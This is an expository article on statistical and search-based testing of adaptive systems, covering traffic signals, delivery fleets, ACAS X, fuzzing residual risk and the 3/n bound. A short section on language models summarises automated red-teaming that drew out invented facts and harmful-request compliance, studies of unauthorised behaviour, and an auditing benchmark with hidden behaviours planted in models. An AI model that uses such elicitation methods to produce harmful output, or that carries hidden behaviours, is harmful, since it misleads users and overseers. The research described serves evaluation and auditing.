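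The researchers applied the method to a mission-critical system in which a laptop works with five connected devices. There are 40,320 ways to order starting up, opening the application, running a scan and connecting the devices, but only about 7,000 are possible and meaningfully different. Testers had to connect the devices by hand, so running 7,000 tests was impractical. The researchers began with 12 tests that covered every order of any three events. Six of these tests were impossible because they ran the scan before the application was open, so the researchers rearranged them.

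The tests revealed several errors that did not come from the order of just two events, and the two-test set would have missed them. This is good evidence that covering three events was worth the extra tests on this system. But this is only one system, its details are confidential, and the researchers did not compare their tests with random orders.

Their method assumes that each event happens exactly once, but rain and rush hours recur at a traffic signal. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2023), in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, allow repetition. They start from six tests that cover every pair of values of four on-off settings, and imagine running them on a program that reads and writes files. Test 4 writes from the beginning of a file until the file is full. Test 3 writes from the current position, which causes an error if the file is already full. Running the six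 tests in numerical order misses the error, but running test 4 before test 3 reveals it.

They then prove that a series of tests covers every order of s combinations exactly when it contains s complete covering arrays, one after another. For the ten settings above, running the six tests twice in a row covers all 180 × 180 = 32,400 orders of two pairs, because each round includes every pair of values. This works only if the tester does not reset the system between tests.

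In these orders, other inputs may come between the two combinations, and those inputs also matter for a learning system. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) also measures coverage of combinations that directly follow each other.

### Failures that both approaches miss

Testing in order of probability leaves rare cases until last, however serious they are. Suppose the example junction has another modifier, an ambulance approaching on the side road, with probability 0.001. At least 99 cases are more likely, so a tester who stops after 60 never tests it.

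Ranking cases by probability times severity would not solve this, because a scenario could then rank above the one it came from, and the algorithm would no longer produce the right order. It is simpler to put the ambulance into the base scenario and run a second search from there. In their 2023 plan for training a learning speed-limit controller, Kušić and colleagues set aside a share of scenarios for rare traffic conditions. They base the number on how often these conditions occur or how well the controller has to perform in them, whichever gives more scenarios.

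Interaction coverage is more likely to include the ambulance. If the tester lists the ambulance as one of the ten settings, it appears in three of the six tests, however rare it is in practice. But each test is still only one run, and a failure that needs the ambulance, rain and a closed lane together may not appear in any of them.

The probabilities may also be wrong. The 2023 paper notes that they have to come from past data and depend on when that data was collected, since measurements taken around the clock contain many quiet night hours and few rush hours. In the worked example, the probability that the changes stop matters most. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the other three rise in proportion, the same seven tests cover 24 per cent of the probability instead of 72. A system that stays in service for years goes through many changes, so its histories are long, and a tester can easily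 overestimate how much the short histories cover.

Interaction coverage avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities, but it still depends on the tester's list of settings. Schumann and Taramarcaz mention a database connection that times out. If nobody thought to list timeouts, no test will include one, and the same is true of a missing modifier. They point out that such omissions affect tests of any system, adaptive or not.

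Failures that occur only after a long history are the hardest to reach with either approach. For example, the learning signal might begin to neglect the side road only after ten consecutive increases in main-road traffic, which would bring the traffic to 2.6 times its original level. If cases are tested in order of probability, 3,036 come before that one. At five minutes a run, a single computer would take more than a week to reach it.

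Repeating the covering array does not help either, although it can produce a history of any length. In the six tests above, each setting is off in test 1 and on in only three of the others, so heavy main-road traffic never lasts more than three tests in a row, however often the tester repeats the array. A tester who wants ten in a row has to write that history by hand or search for it.

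## How can tests be aimed at the failures that matter most?

In *search-based testing*, a program runs a test, measures how badly the system did, and uses the result to construct a harder test. This suits failures that occur only after a long or unusual history, because the program can build one up through many small changes to the test that each make the outcome a little worse.

### Evolving a history that ends badly

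Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency Testing of Self-adapting Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, searched for harmful histories of a simulated delivery fleet. Two vehicles collect and deliver goods on a grid of 10 by 10 points and decide between themselves who takes each order as it arrives. After each round of orders, a program called the advisor analyzes what the vehicles did. If the same orders keep recurring and the vehicles drive much further than necessary, the advisor works out a better plan and tells a vehicle to ignore certain orders so that the other one takes them. The fleet adapts through these rules, which still apply when the orders suddenly change.

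The test program searches for two sequences of orders. The fleet repeats the *set-up sequence* until it has adapted, then receives the *break sequence*. The program tries to find a pair for which the adapted fleet drives much further on the break sequence than an unadapted fleet would.

The search imitates evolution. It starts with random pairs of sequences and scores each one. The best pairs pass unchanged into the next generation and make up a tenth of it. Another 30 per cent combine parts of two earlier pairs, and the remaining 60 per cent are earlier pairs with an order altered. The score is

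(25 × A + 5 × B + C) ÷ shortest possible distance for the break sequence,

where A is the extra distance that adaptation causes on the break sequence, B is the distance that adaptation saves on the set-up sequence, and C is the adapted fleet's excess over the shortest possible distance on the break sequence. Any negative term counts as zero. A alone would express the aim, but with it the search made slow progress, because many early pairs triggered no adaptation at all. The researchers added B and C to steer the search away from such pairs and from break sequences that the fleet handled almost perfectly.

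They also used what they knew about the system. A rule learned from the set-up sequence can only do harm if the break sequence contains an order that triggers it, so half of the alterations put the same order into both sequences at about the same time. In one pair the search found, the set-up sequence had pickups at points F, L, C and J. The advisor concluded that one vehicle should do everything and told the other to ignore later orders from those points. The break sequence then brought new orders from F and J with other destinations. Because of the rules, the restricted vehicle delivered one of the four orders instead of three, and the total distance rose.

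A tester who reset the fleet before the break sequence would have missed this. Schumann and Taramarcaz planned this kind of test but had not yet programmed it. It would also work for the learning traffic signal, with weeks of simulated traffic as the set-up, a morning with two cars on the side road as the break, and the longest wait as the score.

On the worst pairs the searches found, the adapted fleet drove about twice as far as the unadapted one, and never more than 2.1 times as far. A similar search against the unadapted fleet found orders on which it drove, on average, about 3.5 times the shortest possible distance. Hudson and colleagues conclude that adaptation adds less inefficiency than the basic design already had. But the factor of 2 compares the adapted fleet with the unadapted one, while the factor of 3.5 compares the unadapted fleet with a perfect plan, so the figures don't show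 which fleet can do worse. Both are also lower limits on the worst case, because the searches may have missed worse sequences. Even on this small problem, five searches with ten orders took 19.4 hours.

The score does not reflect how likely a history is. The researchers describe a complete change of orders as a rather extreme situation, and a developer who receives a list of such cases still has to decide which ones are worth fixing.

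### Searching for the likeliest failure

If the surroundings may do anything, a search can produce a failure in almost any system. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's path at the last moment. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. "Adaptive" here describes the test generator, which learns from earlier tests. The system under test may be an ordinary fixed program.

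In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) place the system in a simulator whose environment behaves partly at random. A reinforcement learning program chooses the events that would otherwise be random. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the chosen event's probability, so less likely events earn lower rewards. It receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

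The miss distance leads the program first towards failures, and the logarithms then lead it towards likely ones. Probability-ordered testing also sums logarithms, but it starts with the most likely case, works outwards, and may never reach a failure.

The program doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. For each step, it chooses a *seed*, the number from which the simulator generates its random events. The same seeds in the same order reproduce the whole run. This helps with adaptive systems because a tester can recreate a state that only one particular history produces. The method works only in a simulator, and only if all the randomness comes from the seeds.

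Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search made 2,000 attempts from each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and found a failure from 18 of them. With three aircraft, it found one from 25 of 100. When they compared the search with random simulation on two-aircraft encounters, allowing both the same computing time, random simulation found no failures.

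One three-aircraft failure came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, all three were instructed to climb at the same rate, and they came closer together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

Whether a failure is "likely" depends on the model of the surroundings. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, let the search control a pedestrian's movements and the errors in a simulated car's sensors. The car's control program took account only of pedestrians already in the road, and the search used this to cause collisions. But the simulated pedestrians kept their course on average, whatever the car did, whereas real ones would often stop. Lee and colleagues note a similar problem with their simulator, which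 left out the warning about nearby traffic that real pilots receive before ACAS X tells them to manoeuvre. The sudden manoeuvres in some of the near-collisions are therefore even rarer than the model implies.

Both studies searched short runs. The aircraft encounters lasted at most 50 steps of one second, whereas a learning traffic signal that decides every ten seconds makes more than 8,000 decisions a day. A search over months of traffic would have to use larger planning units, such as whole days, and each attempt would need a long simulation to produce a result.

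### Learning from weaker versions

If each test run shows only success or failure, a search makes little progress before it finds the first failure, because it can't tell a near miss from a safe run. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using failures from earlier in the system's training. A learning system usually fails more often early in training, and often in situations similar to those where it fails later.

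The researchers recorded the starting situation, outcome, and stage of training for each training run. They used these records to train a second network to predict the chance of failure in a given situation. To test the finished system, they drew a random batch of the simulator's usual starting situations, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the system failed.

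In a driving simulator, finding a failure this way took 5 runs for the median system, against 1,000 for random testing. For a simulated human figure that had to stay on its feet, it took 33 runs against 110,000. Random testing found the figure's failures so rarely that a tester who ran just under 300,000 random tests, as many as there had been training runs, would still have had more than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The time needed fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

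The method works only if the finished system fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. This seriously limits its use against undesired adaptation, because a system in service may develop a failure that none of its earlier versions had. For example, if a learning traffic signal always served the side road properly in its first months, the predictor would learn nothing from those records about the signal later neglecting that road.

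### Choosing which tests to repeat

Some systems fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next, so a tester has to repeat tasks and decide how to divide the attempts among them. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) treat this as a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler must also divide plays among machines with unknown odds. They use *Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s that favours promising options but keeps trying uncertain ones.

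They gave each task an impact score based on how much harm a failure would do. Tasks that include an irreversible action get a 5. Tasks that change a booking get a 4 if they involve a payment or need confirmation, and a 3 otherwise. Tasks that only look something up get a 1.

For each task, the method also keeps a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure probability is. Its two parameters, α and β, both start at 1. A failure adds 1 to α and a pass adds 1 to β, and the average of the curve is α ÷ (α + β). Before each trial, the method draws one random value from each task's curve, multiplies it by that task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest product.

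An invented example shows the effect:

| Task | Impact | Results so far | α, β | Average failure probability | Average × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | 5 | 1 failure, 3 passes | 2, 4 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Look up a flight | 1 | 3 failures, 1 pass | 4, 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Change a paid ticket | 4 | none | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The lookup fails most often but rarely gets another trial, because its product can never exceed 1. The ticket change gets many of the next trials because nobody has tried it. If it passes eight times in a row, its parameters become 1 and 9 and its average product falls to 0.4. Because the draws are random, every task still has some chance of another trial.

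The full version of the method also uses predictions for tasks that have not yet been tested. A statistical model estimates each task's failure probability p from features known in advance, such as the number of passengers, and the method adds 2p to α and 2(1 − p) to β. The prediction therefore counts as much as two trials, and real results soon outweigh it.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared test-selection methods on 824 recorded trials of 70 airline customer-service tasks, 24 of which never failed. They measured each method against an oracle that selects trials using all the recorded outcomes. With 50 trials, the oracle can score 250 points by picking 50 failures with impact 5. Thompson sampling with predictions scored 215 points, 86 per cent of the oracle's score, and uniform testing scored 62 points, or 25 per cent. Uniform testing used about a third of its trials on tasks that never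 failed, compared with 3 per cent for Thompson sampling.

A simpler rule achieves much of the gain without Thompson sampling. It usually picks the task with the highest impact times observed failure rate, but picks at random one time in ten. It reached 82 per cent with 50 trials. The gap between the two methods was larger at 300 trials, where Thompson sampling reached 90 per cent and the simpler rule still reached 82.

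Thompson sampling's advantage over uniform testing shrinks as the budget grows. At 700 trials, Thompson sampling found 99.7 per cent of what the oracle found, and uniform testing found 81 per cent. After all 824 trials, every method has found every recorded failure, so the difference must be zero.

The points also count repeated failures of the same task. A method can repeatedly score 5 points from one cancellation task that the agent is already known to fail, though the developers learn less each time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury concede that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. The data come from one set of airline tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer agents may fail less often or at other tasks.

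For each method, the researchers replayed the recorded trials in 30 shuffled orders, which is valid only if the order of the trials does not affect their results. This further restriction matters most for adaptive systems. If a system learns between trials, each test may change the outcome of the next, and a task's α and β may include failures of versions that no longer exist. A tester could give old results less weight over time, but would then have less evidence about every task.

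### Letting the tests develop with the system

Once developers have repaired the failures that a search found, the tests that exposed them reveal little new. Gabor and colleagues therefore propose *scenario coevolution*, in which the test suite develops alongside the system from the start. Developers turn their requirements into a first set of tests and train the system on them. They then search for cases that the system handles badly, add these to the suite, and train the system on them as well. They repeat this cycle, and each search has to find harder cases because the system has improved. Eventually they deploy the test program with the system so that testing can continue during operation.

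Each entry in the suite, called a *scenario*, records a situation, how the system behaved in it, whether that behaviour met the goal, and its score. A new suite counts as at least as hard as the old one if, for every old scenario, it contains one that requires at least as high a score and, where the old scenario met the goal, also requires meeting the goal. For example, a new suite for the learning traffic signal could lower the permitted wait on the side road from five minutes to four, but could not raise it to six.

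This definition compares how demanding the tests are, not which situations they cover. A developer could replace a scenario about the side road with a stricter one about the main road, and the new suite would still count as at least as hard. Gabor and colleagues close this gap by separately recommending that developers keep valid scenarios from earlier phases and check each new version against them.

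They also want the final tests to share as little data as possible with the evolving test suite, because a system can overfit to the tests used in its training. Several independent final tests would be better still, though they acknowledge that independent data is usually very limited.

Their paper contains no experiments, but a result from Uesato and colleagues supports the idea that the search has to continue. Besides using their predictor, they reran all the starting situations in which a system had failed during training. This often required much less testing than choosing situations at random. But one of the five human figures passed every one of these situations and still fell in others, so testing only the old failures would have found nothing wrong with it.

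### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

The more a tester concentrates tests on conditions likely to cause failure, the less the failure rate in those tests reflects the rate in real use. The learning traffic signal in the earlier example fails on about 0.3 per cent of all days. It fails on one in ten days with a nearby closure, which make up 2 per cent of the total, and on one in a thousand of the rest. Simulating only closure days produces a failure after 10 runs on average, instead of 336 when days are sampled at random. But 10 per cent of the closure-day runs fail, more than thirty times the rate in real use.

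The gap is even larger in the tests of ACAS X. The search steered aircraft into a near-collision from 18 per cent of the starting situations. A later version, tested in nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, had a near-collision in about one of every 5,700.

*Importance sampling* can correct for the aim. Every failure counts in proportion to how common its situation is in use compared with the tests. Suppose a tester simulates 50 closure days and 50 ordinary days. Each failure on a closure day then counts as 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and each failure on an ordinary day as 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. On average, the closure days produce 5 failures and the ordinary days 0.05, which gives

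(5 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 1.96) ÷ 100 = 0.298 per cent,

the correct failure probability.

The 0.05 failures expected on ordinary days is an average over many sets of 100 runs. In about 95 sets out of 100, no ordinary day fails, and 5 failures on closure days give an estimate of 0.2 per cent. In most of the others, one ordinary day fails and the estimate rises to about 2.2 per cent. The estimates are right on average, but most are too low.

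Uesato and colleagues derive the mix of tests that gives the most precise estimate of the failure probability. Each situation should appear in proportion to its frequency in use multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. For the traffic signal, about 17 per cent of the runs should then be closure days. Aiming the tests makes the first failure about 34 times quicker to find, but even with this mix the tester still needs a little under half as many runs as with randomly chosen days to estimate the failure probability equally well.

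Their experiments followed the same pattern. The predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure 198-fold in the driving simulator and 3,100-fold for the human figure. To estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent reliability, it reduced the number of runs 14-fold in the simulator (from 11,000 to 750) and 34-fold for the human figure (from 510,000 to 15,000).

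These estimates require far fewer tests than random testing, but they depend on the predictor. If it wrongly rates a situation as safe, the tests seldom include that situation, and the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers expect their predictor to overestimate the danger instead, because it learned from weaker systems. A test generator that chooses tests based on earlier results can also introduce adaptive bias.

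### Searching language models

Language models have so many possible inputs that developers also use other models to search them. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in a target model. Part of the training pushes these investigators to vary their prompts rather than repeat one successful trick. Their prompts led the target to invent facts 85 per cent of the time, and every attack succeeded on a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. These results show that a program can find such prompts, but not how often an ordinary user would write one.

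In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate, for each query in a test set, the probability that the model will respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. A single pass or fail would not distinguish a query with a risk of one in a thousand from one with a risk of one in a billion. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases. By extending the trend, they could forecast the emergence of unwanted behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

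The forecast assumes that the trend will continue and that later queries will resemble the tested ones. These assumptions are harder to justify for an adaptive system, because the probability that the same query causes a failure may change between the test and the millionth user.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) measures what makes unwanted behaviour more likely, in response to criticism that research on models' tendency to misbehave relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. The researchers built 11 test environments in which they could vary 12 factors independently, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models, and estimated each factor's effect on unauthorised behaviour. Testers could use these effects to decide where to search for failures, but the probability of failure in use also depends on how often each combination of factors occurs there.

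### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failure because the system is safe or because the search is too weak. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities for the 82 two-aircraft situations from which they found no near-collision. If random tests produce no failures, testers can still put an upper limit on how often the system plausibly fails under the same conditions. They can't do this from 2,000 unsuccessful search attempts unless they know how good the search is.

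The search could not have found a near-collision caused by a faulty sensor or a pilot who refused to climb, however long it ran, because the simulated aircraft had error-free sensors and their pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay. Bandit methods also leave gaps. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a task with few trials and no failures is unexamined and should not count as verified safe.

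One way to measure the quality of a search is to plant failures and count how many it finds. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it. An investigating program questions a model over several turns, uses auditing tools, and then must name the hidden behaviour.

The tools' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the target models. Even a tool that could point to the right behaviour did not always help, because the investigating program did not always use it well. A high success rate on planted failures therefore may not carry over to failures that arise in other ways, such as through months of a system's own experience.

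## How much risk is left when the tests find nothing?

If a tester draws runs at random from the operational profile and all of them pass, the tester can calculate an upper limit on how often the system could plausibly fail. The calculation is simplest for a system that does not change, such as the traffic signal after its makers have frozen its table.

### The 3/n bound

If a system fails each run with probability p, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as p grows. A signal that fails on 1 per cent of days has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 runs in a row. For a signal that fails on 2 per cent of days, the chance is 0.2 per cent.

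Testers usually rule out every value of p that would have given a clean record a probability below 5 per cent. The largest value that remains is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, and it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Runs, all passed | Exact bound | 3/n | Time at five minutes a run |
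|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 104 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% | 29 years |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many runs. If one of 300 runs fails, the bound rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, and the tester needs about 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

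To be likely to pass, the system also has to be much better than the bound the tester wants to establish. A signal that fails on 1 per cent of days has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 runs, while one that fails on 0.1 per cent of days has a 74 per cent chance.

The chance that p lies below the bound depends on how likely that was before the tests as well as on the results, so a confidence of 95 per cent does not mean a 95 per cent chance. Suppose a workshop builds 10,000 controllers, of which 9,900 fail on 1 per cent of days and 100 never fail. All 100 perfect controllers pass 300 runs, but so do about 485 of the others, so 83 per cent of the controllers that pass are faulty.

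### Requirements too strict to test

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered aircraft systems that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

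Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the versions share one failure in a thousand, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. To show that shared failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the versions together for about as long as they would have to test a single system.

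Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, showed how little someone can conclude from watching a system run for t hours without a failure. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the system runs for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this is 50 per cent for the next 1,000 hours and 1 per cent for the next 99,000. Only someone who already had good reasons to trust the system can conclude much more. Littlewood and Strigini considered the possible reasons, such as experience with similar products, a careful development process and formal proofs, and judged that none could justify a figure like one failure in a billion hours.

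Both papers concern extreme requirements. A system that may fail once in 10,000 runs needs 30,000 clean runs, which is expensive but often possible.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

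Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even with no fatal failures in those miles, the upper bound would be 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate for human drivers. For injuries, the mileage is over thirty times RAND's minimum, so researchers can compare injury rates directly. The comparison has to account for differences in roads, because RAND's figures cover the whole United States and Waymo's cars drive in a few cities. Waymo also changed its software during this period, so the miles do not all test the same system.

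### How much is still being discovered?

The 3/n bound is the same whether the last thousand runs all looked alike or every tenth run showed something new. The *Good-Turing estimate* takes this difference into account. It comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German Enigma cipher machine, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the estimate to software testing by way of ecology. An ecologist who has caught a few hundred insects in a rainforest may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet caught. In testing, each run is a catch and each kind of behaviour is a species. The estimate is

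chance that the next run shows a new behaviour ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of runs.

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 days with the frozen traffic signal and sorts them by the pattern of green phases. Forty patterns turn up, eight of them on only one day each. The chance that the next day shows a new pattern is about 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 per cent.

This works because each of the 1,000 days can be compared with the other 999 as if it came after them. Its pattern is new if none of the other days shares it, which is true of eight days. One more random day should have a new pattern about as often. The algebra behind this is that a pattern with probability q appears exactly once in n runs with probability n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that the pattern is missing from n − 1 runs and then appears in the next.

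If the tester has looked at all forty patterns and found them acceptable, a failure can only come with a new pattern, so the chance of a failure on the next day cannot exceed the chance of a new pattern. This argument requires that no pattern include both acceptable behaviour and failures. If the limit on waiting is five minutes, and the same pattern of greens can leave a driver waiting for four minutes on one day and six on another, the bound does not hold.

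For these 1,000 days, 3/n gives 0.3 per cent, lower than the Good-Turing estimate of 0.8 per cent. The 3/n figure also has a stated confidence, whereas the Good-Turing estimate may be too low by chance. But 3/n covers only failures that the pass criterion detects, while the Good-Turing estimate covers every behaviour that nobody has looked at yet, including kinds of failure that nobody thought of.

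Researchers have since found more precise estimators. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* describes a program that searches for an estimator suited to the data. When there were at least as many samples as categories, the estimators it found had a smaller error than Good-Turing in over 93 per cent of runs.

### Behaviours that turn up together

*Fuzzing* tools run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and record which pieces of its code each input reaches. A single run can reach thousands of pieces, and those on the same path appear together, but the Good-Turing estimate counts each one separately.

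*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows the effect with an imaginary program. Its first run reaches 23 pieces of code, so the estimate is 23 ÷ 1 = 23, which is impossible for a probability. The hundredth run is the first to enter a rarely used part of the program. It raises the number of pieces seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21.

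To fix this, they count the runs that contain at least one such piece, however many pieces each run adds. In the example, the hundredth run raises this count from 2 to 3 and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03.

They tested the method on eight widely used programs, generating random inputs for 24 hours and then continuing for another 24 to see how often something new turned up. In one trial on Freetype2, a program that draws fonts, 425 pieces of code had been reached exactly once after 24 hours, by 59 different inputs. When the trial continued for the same number of inputs again, 58 of them reached new code. The Good-Turing estimate, based on the 425 pieces of code, was therefore about seven times too high, while the new method's estimate, based on the 59 inputs, was almost exactly right.

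Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's, but the improvement varied from a factor of about 60 on the database program Sqlite3 to almost nothing on the image library Libpng. On Sqlite3, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. A tester who wanted to stop at that threshold would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using the new method and after almost six hours using Good-Turing. On Libpcap, which captures network traffic, both methods were hours late, because discoveries were too rare for either to measure well.

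Reaching new code is also only a rough guide to failures, since most new code works. In four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme compared the estimates with the actual chance that the next input would reveal a bug not yet found. Good-Turing's error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk, and the new method's was between 39 and 348 times. Both overestimate the risk, which leads to unnecessary testing.

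Fuzzing researchers define residual risk as the chance that the next generated input reveals an undiscovered bug. This measures how much the tool still has to find, but it predicts how often users will meet a failure only if the generated inputs are distributed like real ones.

### Adaptive bias

Many fuzzing tools save each input that reaches new code and change it slightly to produce further inputs, because such variants often reach more new code. The chance of discovering a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign, even though the tested program stays the same. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error in risk estimates *adaptive bias*.

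The error can make the estimate too low. Suppose a tool has run 1,000 inputs. It found nothing new for a long time, until one input opened an unexplored part of the program, and five of the last ten inputs each revealed a behaviour never seen before. Good-Turing gives a 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5 per cent, chance that the next input will reveal something new, but the actual chance is roughly 50 per cent. The estimate is low because it averages over all 1,000 inputs, and most of them ran before the tool reached the new part of the program.

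Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the risk in such campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls to the intended level may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it. With random inputs, the Good-Turing estimator mainly errs by overestimating the risk, so testers continue longer than necessary.

They proposed two kinds of correction, which Lee and Böhme later compared on the same eight programs. One counts only behaviours that have turned up once since the tool last saved a new input. Its estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average and at least 100 on every program. The other makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the tool uses each input. Its results were about 70 times too high, or about 33 times after Lee and Böhme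 added their own method. This is partly because the correction assumes each newly saved input has a 50 per cent chance of leading to something new until the tool has tried it.

An estimate that is 33 times too high is safer than one that is 2,600 times too low, but it is still a poor guide to when to stop testing. The same caution applies to bandit allocation and any other method that chooses tests based on earlier results. Testers who need a reliable estimate can set aside part of the test budget for random runs from the operational profile and apply 3/n to those runs alone.

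### Guarantees for self-adaptive software

The 3/n bound requires a pass criterion, but Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) use the same equation without one in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*. They run n random tests, note the worst result, and ask how often a future run will be worse.

Consider the worst 2 per cent of all possible runs. If none of the n tests falls among them, the worst observed result understates how bad those runs are. This happens with probability 0.98ⁿ. In general, the chance that more than a share ε of future runs will be worse than the worst observed one is

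β = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The bound holds with confidence 1 − β. It comes from *scenario theory*, which control engineers developed to design systems for uncertain conditions. The bound requires no assumption about how the test results are distributed.

Mandrioli and Maggio first applied it to a simulated service for chronically ill elderly people. The service sends requests to outside providers that sometimes fail, and gradually shifts them to the providers that succeed. In 500 tests with random demand and random breakdowns, the worst average was 2.081 attempts per request. Setting ε at 2 per cent makes β 0.00004, so with 99.996 per cent confidence, at most 2 per cent of runs would average more than 2.081 attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the same tests give a bound of 0.6 per cent, or 3/500.

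They compared this with two older methods. One, called Monte Carlo, averages the results of random runs. The average settled at about 1.45 attempts after only 25 tests, but it gives little information about how bad the worst runs are. The other, *extreme value theory*, fits a curve to the largest results and uses it to estimate how likely even larger ones are. When they fitted the curve to the 100 largest results, the estimated chance of needing more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92 per cent. With the 25 largest, it was 0.37 per cent, and the theory gives no rule for choosing between the two.

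Mandrioli and Maggio conclude that scenario theory is the better tool for adaptive software. It is better for determining how far a clean set of tests can be trusted, but it cannot show how much worse than the worst observed result a future run might be. In the same experiment, the worst result stood at 1.85 attempts from test 117 until test 226, which produced 2.08. Had they stopped one test earlier, they could have claimed with 98.9 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of runs would be worse than 1.85. The next result was compatible with that claim, but they could not have predicted the size of the jump from it. Extreme value theory is meant to forecast how much worse future results could be. Monte Carlo testing is also more useful than the comparison suggests, because a tester who counts how many random runs cross a fixed limit obtains the 3/n bound.

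Their second application was a video encoder that adjusts its settings from frame to frame. They ran four adaptation strategies on the same 160 sports videos from YouTube and measured how far each fell short of its targets for image quality and file size. With 160 tests, they can be 99.2 per cent confident that at most 3 per cent of videos would give worse results than the worst observed. They also report 96 per cent confidence that the share is at most 1 per cent, but their formula gives only 80 per cent confidence for that bound.

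For image quality, extreme value theory favoured either a simple learning strategy or a rule-based one, depending on how many large results were included in the fit. Scenario theory gave both strategies the same probability of exceeding their worst results, so it could not show which was better. The learning strategy had the lower average error, at 0.0135 compared with 0.0315 for the rule-based strategy.

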